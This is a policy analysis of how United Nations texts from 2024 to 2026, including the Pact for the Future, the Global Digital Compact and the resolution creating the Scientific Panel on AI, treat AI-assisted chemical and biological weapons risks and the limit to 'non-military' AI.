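The Pact comes closest to linking AI with weapons of mass destruction in Action 23, on terrorism. Leaders agreed to counter the threat of terrorists misusing new technologies, including digital technologies and financial instruments. That commitment would clearly cover a group that planned a chemical attack with the help of an AI model.

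However, the clause names neither AI nor any weapon, and the rest of Action 23 is mostly about propaganda, financing and the conditions in which terrorism spreads. Leaders also promised to stop the flow of "material means" to terrorists, a phrase that covers chemicals and laboratory equipment but hardly advice from a chatbot. Someone who makes ricin to kill a relative has no terrorist purpose, so the clause would not apply, although clause (e) of Action 26 still might.

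In the chapter on science and technology, leaders warned instead that innovation can deepen divides between countries, widen the gender gap, entrench discrimination and harm human rights. Most of their commitments in the chapter aim to spread technology more widely. Under the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 13 September, governments were to support the use of "emerging and open source technologies", especially in developing countries. Negotiators attached no condition about misuse. Open release benefits poorer countries, but it also means that a developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw a model that turns out to give dangerous help.

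Action 54 concerns the international response to "complex global shocks". In the zero draft, negotiators set out the idea behind it, an Emergency Platform that the Secretary-General would convene when a shock hit several regions of the world and called for a coordinated response. The platform would not be permanent and would have to respect national sovereignty. A pandemic engineered with AI would have met the draft's test, as would a natural one. The platform would have dealt with the damage but done nothing to stop someone from making the pathogen in a laboratory.

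### How the text changed during 2024

Successive drafts show what negotiators added and removed. The table takes the wording of the first revision from Javier Surasky's *Pact for the Future Rev-2 (Part 3)* (2024), which compares the first two revisions line by line. The second revision is the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 17 July.

| Text | Misuse of AI | Military AI | Biological risks | WMD and non-State actors |
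| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, 26 January | Assess new technologies in general, including misuse by non-State actors and for terrorism | Develop norms, rules and principles | Anticipate, coordinate and prepare; in the same section as AI | Strengthen measures to prevent acquisition |
| First revision | Concern about misuse of AI "by non-state actors and for terrorist purposes" | Establish "robust mechanisms", such as norms, rules and principles | Improve processes; now in the action on disarmament | None, by Surasky's account |
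| Second revision, 17 July | Concern about misuse of AI, without the phrase on non-State actors | Identify and address risks | Same, with a new clause on measures against biological weapons | Strengthen measures to prevent acquisition |
| Fourth revision, 13 September | Concern about "existing and potential" risks from misuse of AI | Identify and address existing and potential risks | Same, "in accordance with" the BWC | Same |
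| Adopted text, 22 September | No sentence specific to AI | Continue to assess risks | Same clause without the reference to the BWC; promise to strengthen the BWC in the opening paragraph | Same |

None of these texts mentions AI helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, so negotiators did not delete such a reference from one of these versions to the next. The January version came closest, with AI and biological risks in neighbouring paragraphs (89 and 90) under the heading "Emerging domains and new technologies". The biological paragraph also mentioned biotechnology "applied to the military domain". Negotiators later moved biological risks into the action on disarmament and left AI with the digital technologies.

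The first revision expressed concern about the use of AI by non-State actors and terrorists. The second revision weakened the text by dropping the reference to those users, though it kept the concern. If the reference had survived, governments would have acknowledged the danger from private misuse of AI in the same chapter in which they promised to keep WMD from non-State actors. They would still only have expressed concern, without taking on any duty to act.

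A less noticeable deletion may have mattered more. According to Surasky, the first revision committed governments to strengthening "transparency, accountability and oversight mechanisms" for AI and other data-driven technology, in support of international peace and security. This commitment, which was gone by 17 July, covered the technology's development and deployment as well as its use, and the wording he reports did not confine it to armed forces. Officials could have read it as a reason to oversee companies whose models produce advice on pathogens.

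The last big change came in the nine days before adoption. The 13 September draft still had a separate Action 29 on the misuse of digital technologies and AI, with six clauses. Negotiators merged it with the action on emerging technologies and cut most of it. They removed the sentence expressing concern about AI misuse and changed "identify and address" the risks of military AI to "continue to assess" them, so a government can fulfil the new version by studying the risks without acting on them.

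The drafts give no reasons for the merger. A dispute over cyber rules would explain it at least as well as a dispute over AI, because four of the six clauses in the old Action 29 were about how states should behave in cyberspace, and those were dropped too.

Some late changes made the Pact stronger. The 13 September draft committed governments only to "uphold relevant agreements" on biological weapons, but in the adopted text they promised to strengthen the BWC itself. However, the adopted text omits the July draft's call for every country to join the treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which would have applied to states still outside the BWC.

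### The New Agenda for Peace

Secretary-General Guterres had made proposals on peace and security in a July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*. In the zero draft, negotiators welcomed its recommendations and linked them to preventing hostilities "on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace" and to dealing with interrelated global threats. By the second revision, states would only "take into account" the recommendations.

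The commitments on technology were also weakened during the negotiations. The January draft would have committed states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "without delay" and to write international norms for military AI. The first revision set a deadline of 2026 for the treaty. By July, negotiators had dropped both the deadline and the commitment to write norms for military AI. Governments were cutting back even on the two AI subjects that diplomats had discussed most, so a new commitment on AI and biological weapons would have gone against the general direction of the talks.

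Guterres nevertheless presented the outcome as progress. In remarks after the adoption, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reproduces, he said that AI was developing in "a moral and legal vacuum" and welcomed the Pact's steps on lethal autonomous weapons. "Vacuum" describes autonomous weapons, which have no treaty of their own, better than it describes AI-assisted biological weapons. The BWC has banned biological weapons since 1975, however they are made, but governments have not agreed on how to deal with AI tools that could help make them.

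### The Seoul Blueprint

In the same month, at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, a smaller group of governments endorsed a sentence on AI and WMD proliferation that the Pact lacks. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) stresses "the need to prevent AI technologies from being used to contribute to the proliferation" of WMD. It applies to states and to non-State actors, "including terrorist groups".

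The paragraph goes further than the Pact in two other ways. Governments stated that AI should support, not hinder, disarmament and arms control. They also called it crucial to keep human control over all actions that inform and carry out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such control would cover the problem of false warnings, which leaders left out of Action 25.

Although the Blueprint as a whole is about armed forces, its proliferation clause refers simply to "AI technologies", so it can apply to a civilian using a commercial chatbot. The next paragraph covers only the military domain, where it calls for controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful AI capabilities.

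The clause is weak in practice, however. The Blueprint is not binding, and its twenty paragraphs include no method for preventing proliferation. Governments proposed testing, legal reviews and national oversight for military AI, but they did not propose testing whether models can help with pathogens or poisons. Their list of forums doing related work included the expert group on autonomous weapons, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament, but not the BWC, the OPCW or the 1540 Committee.

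More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. China and roughly 30 others did not, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a news article that draws on Reuters.

### Why the Pact lacks the clause

The Pact may differ from the Seoul Blueprint because leaders adopted it by consensus, so a determined minority could have contested any sentence. The Blueprint needed support only from governments that liked it, and the 63 that endorsed it make up about a third of the UN's 193 members. China had just declined to endorse the Blueprint, which contained the WMD clause, and it might have resisted the same clause in New York.

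There is no direct evidence that China objected to the language on proliferation. It turned down the whole Blueprint, and its objection may have concerned any of the twenty paragraphs or the summit itself. The same paragraph covers proliferation and human control of nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power could easily accept the language on one and dislike the language on the other. China also joined the consensus on the Pact, including the promise to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-State actors, so its known position is compatible with the aim of the Seoul clause.

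The consensus rule also does not explain why resolution 79/239 on military AI, which came three months later, lacked the clause. The General Assembly put the resolution to a vote, so its opponents could not block it. Its sponsors, who had hosted the first two REAIM summits, may have left the clause out to win more votes, but this is also a guess.

The order of events suggests a less dramatic explanation. The drafts already lacked the clause in January, eight months before Seoul, when negotiators were still making ambitious promises about autonomous weapons and military AI. A proposal may still have been blocked. Surasky says the talks took place behind closed doors, so a delegation could have suggested the language and lost without leaving a trace in the published texts. But the simpler explanation is that negotiators divided the work by subject. Disarmament had its own action, military AI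 had another and civilian AI had the Compact. A danger that involves both a civilian chatbot and a banned weapon had no obvious place, and could have been left out without anyone arguing for its omission.

### Adoption and follow-up

The General Assembly adopted the Pact by consensus after a last-minute challenge. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that a group of countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria proposed an amendment opposing intervention in matters of national sovereignty and favouring decisions by governments. This would have played down the role of civil society and companies. As Global Issues describes it, the amendment did not concern weapons or AI. But any serious control of AI misuse would also raise the question of what role companies should have, since private companies hold most of the tests and records.

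Follow-up has been easier to trace for AI than for biological weapons. The United Nations lists the commitments on which it reports progress on its page *About the Pact*. In November 2025, the list for the peace and security chapter had eleven entries, including a request that the Secretary-General keep reporting on science and technology (Action 27, clause (e)). None of the entries came from Actions 25 or 26.

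Governments may still have acted on biological risks. The list appears to track jobs for the UN, such as reports and reviews, while the WMD clauses in Action 26 are promises by states. But those promises have no deadline, responsible office or reporting requirement, and nobody at the UN is assigned to check whether governments follow clause (c) or clause (e).

The BWC's working group is doing the substantive work on clause (d). It began before the Pact and was still going through draft recommendations in August 2025. If its members agree on a mechanism to review advances in science, that mechanism could examine AI, but it would result mainly from the treaty's own process rather than the Pact.

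The Assembly set up its own process on military AI through resolution 79/239. In June 2025 the Secretary-General published a summary of states' submissions under the resolution. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications…* (2025) covers opportunities and challenges, proposals for rules, existing initiatives and possible next steps. The Assembly then adopted a further resolution, 80/58. These steps amount to the continued assessment that governments promised in clause (d) of Action 27, although they follow from resolution 79/239 and not from the Pact. The outcome document of the third REAIM summit, in 2026, notes both resolutions and the continuing work of the expert group on autonomous weapons.

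Support for the REAIM process has shrunk. Governments met in A Coruña, Spain, early in 2026 and produced a document called "Pathways to Action". It drew less support than the documents of the first two summits, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Digital Pakistan reports that neither the United States nor China endorsed the document. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, so the governments behind the WMD clause have lost the support of their most important AI power. RSIS also considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

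## The Global Digital Compact and the limit to non-military AI

World leaders put most of their commitments on civilian AI in the *Global Digital Compact*, an annex to the Pact. Governments agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue under the Compact's fifth objective, which is to enhance the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". They also limited the Compact to "the non-military domain". The General Assembly applied the same limit to the two bodies' work when it set them up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

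Chemical and biological misuse of AI is hard to classify as military or non-military, because a civilian product such as a commercial chatbot could help someone make a weapon such as a nerve agent. Whether the Panel may study the chatbot's role depends on how its members interpret one clause in the resolution's preamble.

### The Compact's AI objective

Governments made four general commitments in paragraph 55, which the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. They agreed to assess the future directions and implications of AI systems, make their approaches to governance more compatible, help developing countries build and use AI, and promote transparency and "robust human oversight". None of the commitments mentions weapons, terrorists or any other security threat. The commitment to assess implications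 is the most useful for addressing WMD risks, because it would cover a model that could correct a novice's mistakes in growing a pathogen. Paragraph 56 concerns the Panel.

The language on risk is just as general. The third revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 11 July, recognises that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". It aims to reduce them in ways that advance sustainable development and human rights, and does not mention security.

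Earlier drafts were no more specific. The United Nations warned in the zero draft of April 2024 that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us", a warning that covers both the abuse of technology and a country's failure to benefit from it.

The scope of the AI objective narrowed during drafting. In the first revision, its title was about strengthening the governance of "emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence". The title in the second revision listed AI first, followed by emerging technologies, and the adopted title mentions only AI. The broader title could have covered the machines that make DNA to order, which someone might need to turn an AI model's advice into a virus. But the Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation, so by "emerging technologies" its drafters may have meant quantum computers.

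CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* reports that the zero draft also included the Panel and the Dialogue, along with a UN office for digital technology. The draft came about five months before the Advisory Body's final report, so the body was backing ideas that diplomats were already considering. It also asked for more than they later agreed to. Its proposed panel would have issued ad hoc reports on new risks, and it suggested that UNODA could contribute to the policy dialogue on AI in military systems, a contribution that the Assembly's limit to non-military AI rules out.

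### Where the phrase came from

The General Assembly used the phrase "non-military domain" before the Compact did, in resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024. The United States promoted the resolution as a step towards an international framework for AI. Governments defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, for the purpose of that resolution, as systems in the non-military domain, and listed the stages of their life cycle from pre-design onwards. The phrase limited the scope of that resolution only and did not restrict any UN body.

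The limit to non-military AI reached the Compact in the summer of 2024. In a mailing-list discussion that August, Kiki Fong Lim traced it to the second revision, where it appeared four times in passages on capacity-building. Karakhanyan (2024) replied, asking what the words meant. Negotiators may have wanted to ensure that a promise to share AI with poorer countries did not extend to military technology, though no published explanation confirms this.

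By 11 July they had moved the phrase to paragraph 4, where it covers all the Compact's objectives, principles, commitments and actions. Sweden and Zambia, which led the talks, then put the draft under a silence procedure, meaning that the text stands unless a government objects by a deadline. Many objected, including the European Union, the Group of 77 (the main alliance of developing countries), the United States, Canada and Australia, according to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). The phrase stayed in the text, whether or not any of them had objected to it.

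In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, which has the opposite limit to the Global Digital Compact's. It notes the possible effects of AI "in the military domain" on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, but excludes civilian AI.

| Date | Text | Wording | What the wording restricts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | AI systems "in the non-military domain" | The meaning of one term |
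| 26 June 2024 | Compact, second revision | The same phrase, four times | Capacity-building |
| 11 July 2024 | Compact, third revision | Actions "in the non-military domain" | The whole Compact |
| 24 December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 | "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain" | The resolution on military AI |
| 4 June 2025 | Draft on the Panel and Dialogue, second revision | Actions "in the non-military domain" | Nothing new: it describes the Compact |
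| 24 June 2025 | Same draft, third revision | "focuses on" non-military AI | The resolution |
| 17 July 2025 | Same draft, fourth revision | "limited to the non-military domain" | The resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Same | Same |

### What the clause governs

The final wording is in the preamble of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Governments adopted the resolution on the understanding that it and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". The same clause also excludes any AI that serves military purposes.

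The preamble of an Assembly resolution gives background and helps readers interpret the numbered paragraphs, where governments record their decisions. The limit does not appear in the numbered paragraphs, so a lawyer could call it an aid to interpretation. But "are limited to" is worded like a rule, and a government that wanted to stop a discussion would cite it as a rule.

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs where they think these are needed. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. They report to the Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Dialogue.

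The Panel's powers would allow serious work on chemical and biological misuse. Its members could write a brief on AI and pathogens without needing permission, or set up a working group on the subject. UNODA's staff cannot join the Panel because they are UN employees, but members could still consult them. The main constraint is that the Panel synthesises existing research and does not test models itself.

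**The Dialogue.** Governments, companies and others meet for up to two days a year. The Assembly gave them seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
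- open-source software, open data and open AI models

A session on AI-assisted weapon-making would fit most easily under the theme of safe and secure systems, and one on models that anyone can download would fit under the last theme. Whether either is held depends on the two co-chairs, who choose the main topics each year. The Assembly's general aim for the discussions is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides, and the co-chairs could spend both days on that aim without discussing weapons.

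### The negotiation

The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reports. Consultations began on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and governments held five readings of the first full draft in April and May.

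The early papers gave the panel a broader scope. In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, the ambassadors proposed that the panel assess the "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" of AI, look ahead for new developments and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The paper does not limit the panel to non-military AI.

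The zero draft followed on 19 March. ICC (2025), a business federation, reproduced the draft's numbered paragraphs alongside its own comments. Those paragraphs still gave the Panel the job of assessing capabilities, through "timely and adaptive outputs", and did not exclude military AI. The preamble, which ICC left out, may have contained such a limit. ICC wanted the Panel to conduct no new research and to collect findings from other bodies, including the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Governments accepted the restriction on new research but did not name the institutes. Naming them would have pointed the Panel towards the people most likely to have tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

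By the first revision, on 15 May, the Panel's task had narrowed to "opportunities, risks, and impacts", according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. For biological misuse, this change may have mattered as much as the non-military limit. Assessing a model's capabilities can give warning of what it could help someone do before anyone has done it. The Panel can still treat a dangerous capability as a risk, but it no longer has an explicit duty to look for one. Because the Panel issues one report a year, a model released just after the Dialogue could go unassessed for many months, unless the co-chairs raised it in an update to the Assembly.

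The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, uses the non-military phrase only to describe the Compact. In their covering letter, ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they had used their own attempts to bridge disagreements and edits proposed by member states, but they did not say which states' edits they had used.

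Within two weeks, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital objected in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the draft now limited the two bodies to non-military applications and so risked excluding many dual-use systems "that carry clear human rights implications". This overstated the effect of the June wording, which restricted neither body directly, but it predicted the next two drafts well. The group was concerned with human rights and did not mention biological or chemical weapons.

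The Group of 77 and China also refused to support the second revision, but for a different reason. According to Global Partners Digital, they wanted institutional arrangements that would do more to help developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws.

On 24 June the United Nations published a third revision in which the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch the "development or use" of AI for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* presented this as a clarification. Three weeks later, in July, the fourth revision replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the limit to the activities of both bodies. This removed the room that the earlier wording would have left for the Panel to look at military systems if the evidence led there.

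Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent out the July text as a final draft and gave governments until one o'clock the next afternoon to object. A fifth revision followed on 1 August but left the limit to non-military AI unchanged. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote.

The speeches that day do not explain the limit. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, listed the group's priorities as capacity-building, participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework (Group of 77, 2025). The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental participants.

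The published drafts, letters and speeches therefore do not show which governments wanted the limit or whether any resisted it. Several had a motive to want it. The United States had promoted the 2024 resolution that contained the phrase, and it later opposed UN work on both civilian and military AI. Russia had voted against the first resolution on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored that resolution, had reason not to want a rival forum. It may also be that nobody pushed hard for the limit. Diplomats like wording that everyone has already accepted, and by 2025 this phrase had appeared in two consensus texts.

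### What counts as a military purpose

The clause tests both the domain an AI system or activity belongs to and the purpose the AI serves, and the two tests can give different answers. The resolution defines neither "non-military domain" nor "military purposes". The June draft referred to "development or use", which would at least have made clear that a civilian model could fall outside the limit because of how a soldier used it.

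The table applies the clause to five invented cases and compares it with the BWC and the CWC. The middle column is interpretation, because no court or UN body has ruled on the clause.

| Case | May the Panel study it? | Do the conventions ban it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A man asks a commercial chatbot how to make ricin and prepares it to kill a relative | Probably | Yes |
| A rebel army uses a downloaded model to make toxic gas for its shells | Unclear | Yes |
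| A government's military laboratory trains a model to design nerve agents for use in war | No | Yes |
| The same laboratory uses a protein model to develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers | Probably not | No |
| A company uses a model to find a new pesticide | Yes | No |

The ricin case is the most important, and the natural reading allows the Panel to study it. A chatbot sold to the public belongs to the civilian domain, and murder is not a military purpose. The same is true of most terrorist plots, though a government might argue that any use of a weapon of mass destruction is military by nature. That argument would also put ordinary police work against such plots in the military domain, which few governments would accept.

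The rebel army is harder to classify because its model is civilian but its purpose looks military, so one half of the clause would include it and the other would seem to exclude it. The Panel could avoid the problem by studying the model and not the user. It could examine whether a downloadable model gives accurate advice on toxic gas, which is a question about a civilian product and has the same answer whoever asks.

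### The case for the limit

Governments find it very hard to agree on military AI. In 2025, after more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, they were still arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal" in their description of the weapons under discussion, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 military AI summit in A Coruña signed its declaration, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). Given these disagreements, governments might never have created a scientific panel with authority to examine armies' targeting software.

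Critics can answer that the Assembly did not need consensus, since it could have outvoted the objectors, as it has on military AI. They can add that the limit did not win over the United States for long. Within a month of the adoption, the United States had rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council, arguing that centralised control would stifle innovation, and stayed away from its launch.

Still, the limit to non-military AI may have helped the AI resolution pass. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It was clearly willing to oppose a text alone, but it let the AI resolution pass without a vote. A text that covered military AI would have given it a stronger reason to object.

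This argument is about battlefield AI. Military powers disagree about autonomous weapons because some want to build and use them, but all of these powers promised in the Pact to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-State actors. A government with a military biodefence laboratory might worry about outside scrutiny, but the Panel could study commercial chatbots without examining the laboratory.

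UN members already discuss military AI elsewhere, so including it in the Dialogue would risk duplication. According to Just Security, the expert group on autonomous weapons was due to finish its work in September 2026, and a review conference in November will decide what comes next. Governments also met in Geneva in June 2026 for the UN's first exchange on AI in the military domain (Klare, 2026). If the Dialogue took up the same subjects a few weeks later, governments that were losing an argument in one forum could move it to another.

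The 2024 resolution on military AI excludes the civilian domain, so the process that grew out of it has no clear mandate to discuss civilian models, such as commercial chatbots, that help people make weapons. If the Panel and the Dialogue also decline the subject because it involves weapons, none of the UN's AI processes will cover it.

The BWC's members and the OPCW already follow scientific developments, which a supporter of the limit could cite in its defence. But they start from pathogens and chemicals, and a Panel report on what current models can do would give them material they would otherwise have to collect themselves. That is a reason for the Panel to cooperate with them more than a reason for the limit.

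One argument for limiting the Panel to non-military AI is that it protects the Panel's scientific standing. Much of the evidence on military AI is secret. Since the Panel only synthesises existing research, its members would have to rely on leaks, manufacturers' claims and statements by governments with an interest in the outcome. The members also come from countries that may be military rivals, and a chapter comparing the performance of different countries' drones could split them along national lines. This is probably the best of the three arguments for excluding battlefield AI.

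In biology, too, companies and governments withhold their most alarming test results, and a careless report could help someone make a weapon. But there are published studies on whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, and specialists disagree about what they show. The Assembly created the Panel to sort out scientific disputes of this kind. Its members can describe how strong the evidence is without publishing a method for making a weapon.

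### The case against it

**Civilian models can help people make weapons.** The European Union's rules for commercial AI address this danger. Under the EU's AI Act, the "systemic risk" of the most advanced models includes lowering barriers to chemical or biological weapons development, according to Bruun and colleagues. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, directs developers to assess four risks by default. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, followed by offensive cyber operations, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By January 2026, most major Western companies had signed the code, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had joined.

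The EU has traditionally separated the governance of military and civilian AI, much as the UN does, yet it treats help with a biological weapon as a risk of civilian models. This example counts against the strictest reading of the UN's limit, but it also supports the limit's defenders, because it shows that a non-military mandate can cover this risk if its drafters include it. Governments did not include it in resolution 79/325, and left the panel's members to work out for themselves that weapons made with civilian tools were within their remit.

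Under the general purpose criterion, the conventions ban or allow work according to its purpose, whether soldiers or civilians do it. The UN instead limits the Panel to non-military AI. In the table above, the Panel may study the man with the ricin but not the military laboratory designing nerve agents, although the conventions ban both. It probably also may not study the vaccine work, which the conventions allow.

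Defenders of the limit can fairly say that it divides work between UN bodies and was never meant to decide what is lawful. Any such division will place some related matters under different bodies. This would fully answer the objection if every matter had been assigned to a body. The nerve-agent laboratory arguably falls under the resolution on military AI, and the OPCW deals with the chemical weapon itself, but the commercial model in the ricin case could be left without any body responsible for it.

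**Dual-use systems.** Global Partners Digital's objection applies most clearly to technology such as facial recognition, which an army can use at a checkpoint and police can use at a demonstration. The Panel can still examine the police use, because the clause excludes military purposes, not every technology with a military use. Similar reasoning applies to a model with knowledge of pathogens, which is not a military system just because armies could also use it.

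The limit therefore restricts work on chemical and biological misuse less than its wording first suggests. It excludes state weapons programmes, which matter, but not private actors who use commercial models to make weapons. The practical danger is that panel members who want all governments to accept their report may avoid any paragraph containing the word "weapon", and co-chairs who want a calm meeting may keep such items off the agenda. The members first had to decide whether to discuss weapons when they wrote their Preliminary Report of 2026.

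Governments can settle the matter in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when they review the Compact and may reconsider the terms of both bodies. Before that, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The July 2025 draft would have had governments negotiate a declaration on these priorities, which would have carried more weight. Governments could use either the review or the consultations to add a sentence stating that the non-military limit does not prevent the Panel from assessing whether civilian AI helps people make prohibited weapons. They could do this without having to agree on autonomous weapons or military targeting.

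## The Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report

When the Panel's members wrote their first report, published on 1 July 2026, they had to decide what the non-military limit on their work excluded. They kept chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors within their remit and left out misuse that concerns the military domain. But in about forty pages of text, they touched on the subject in only four passages, none longer than about fifty words (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

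### The members and how they worked

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel, and China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Co-chair Maria Ressa described them at the report's launch as physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, along with a philosopher and a journalist, according to an automatic UN transcript. The journalist is Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines whose main concern is disinformation. Her co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of research on the risks of advanced AI.

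Neither Ressa's list nor the members' own summary of their disciplines, which runs from core technical AI to policy and ethics, includes biosecurity or arms control. Nobody seems to have joined the Panel as a specialist in weapons, though professions are only a rough guide to what forty people know, and a doctor may well understand infectious disease.

Bengio explained the division of labour to governments on 19 June, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), another automatic transcript. The members formed seven working groups, and each member ranked the groups and chose the one where their expertise would be most useful. The group closest to weapons dealt with "security, systems and environmental implications", so it also had to cover energy, water, critical minerals and electronic waste. Members could read every group's drafts and attend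 any meeting, so they could point out what was missing from the work of groups they had not joined.

After a first meeting in March, the panel's members spent three days together in Madrid in April and held more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. Bengio told governments that the members could not have written a comprehensive report in that time, so they had chosen what mattered most for policy decisions.

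In Madrid the panel's members also agreed on what to do if one of them rejected a conclusion. Each member could sign off on the finished text or refuse, and the report would have recorded any refusal at the end, but nobody refused. One member therefore could not have vetoed a passage on pathogens, although several together could have persuaded the others to weaken or drop it. Ressa warned governments that forty people who must agree "build toward the center", and said governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

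Nine UN staff members acted as rapporteurs. They came from the UN's bodies for industrial development, telecommunications, human rights, peace operations, and education, science and culture. None came from UNODA or the World Health Organization.

### The four passages

In the executive summary, the members warned that a growing gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". As an example, they wrote that AI may allow novices to do harm in fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. They named biotechnology without explaining what a novice might do with it, and they gave it no more weight than investment fraud, although its misuse could start an epidemic.

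The next reference comes near the end of a box on the cyber capabilities of advanced models. There the members noted that the danger extends beyond the digital, because these models might also help private actors to spread "biological or other threats". They attributed this to "recent evaluation standards", but the source they cited is an interim review, the First Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and others published in October 2025. The full 2026 edition had been available for months when the Panel's report came out, and the members cited it seven times on other matters, from mathematics competitions to the weakness of governance rules.

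The preliminary report then lists chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors as one of seven areas in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not yet draw confident conclusions. According to the members, research indicates that people with access to AI need less and less expertise to make and use bioengineered agents, but scientists still poorly understand how large this risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. The entry's heading includes chemical technologies, but the text below it does not address them, since a nerve agent, for example, is not bioengineered and cannot cause a pandemic.

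The members did not identify the studies they had in mind, which is common on the list, where six of the seven entries have no reference. For the other topics, though, earlier chapters cite research. On jobs, for example, the members cited American data in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. The only earlier discussion of bioengineered agents is the sentence in the cyber box.

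In the last passage, the members wrote that resolution 79/325 "explicitly limits" them to the non-military domain, treating a clause in the preamble as a firm rule. They therefore left out military AI and autonomous weapons. They added that risks from the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies also fall outside their mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

The resolution does not mention chemistry or biology, so the members inferred this consequence themselves. Their reading of the clause is reasonable, and the qualifier is helpful because, by excluding only the military part, they accepted that the rest falls within their remit. A government that wants the Panel to examine chatbots and home-made poisons can now cite the members' own text.

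Apart from general phrases such as "or other threats", the members wrote nothing about AI and nuclear or radiological weapons.

Biology and chemistry appear much more often as success stories. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. The members credited it with speeding up work on drugs, vaccines and antibiotic resistance. They also praised self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans and runs experiments, for producing data on new materials more than ten times faster. They did not ask whether such tools could help someone cause harm. The report mentions smallpox, a long-standing worry in biosecurity, only once, as an example of a word that translation software got wrong. The software rendered it as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

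### Two pages on hacking

The box that contains the sentence on biological threats runs over two pages, and nearly all of it is about finding and exploiting software flaws. The members described how advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, had performed within weeks of testing in spring 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in widely used video software, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting the problem.

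The panel also reported that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI system must reproduce known flaws in real programs, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Attacks on AI coding assistants, which the panel discussed separately, succeeded in up to 84% of attempts.

There are good reasons for some of this imbalance. Researchers can test hacking on computers they own, count the flaws and publish the details once someone has fixed them. They cannot ask volunteers to build a dangerous pathogen, and a published description of a successful method would remain dangerous. Mythos also gave the members a well-documented event from April, just as they were planning the report in Madrid, while nothing comparable had happened in biology.

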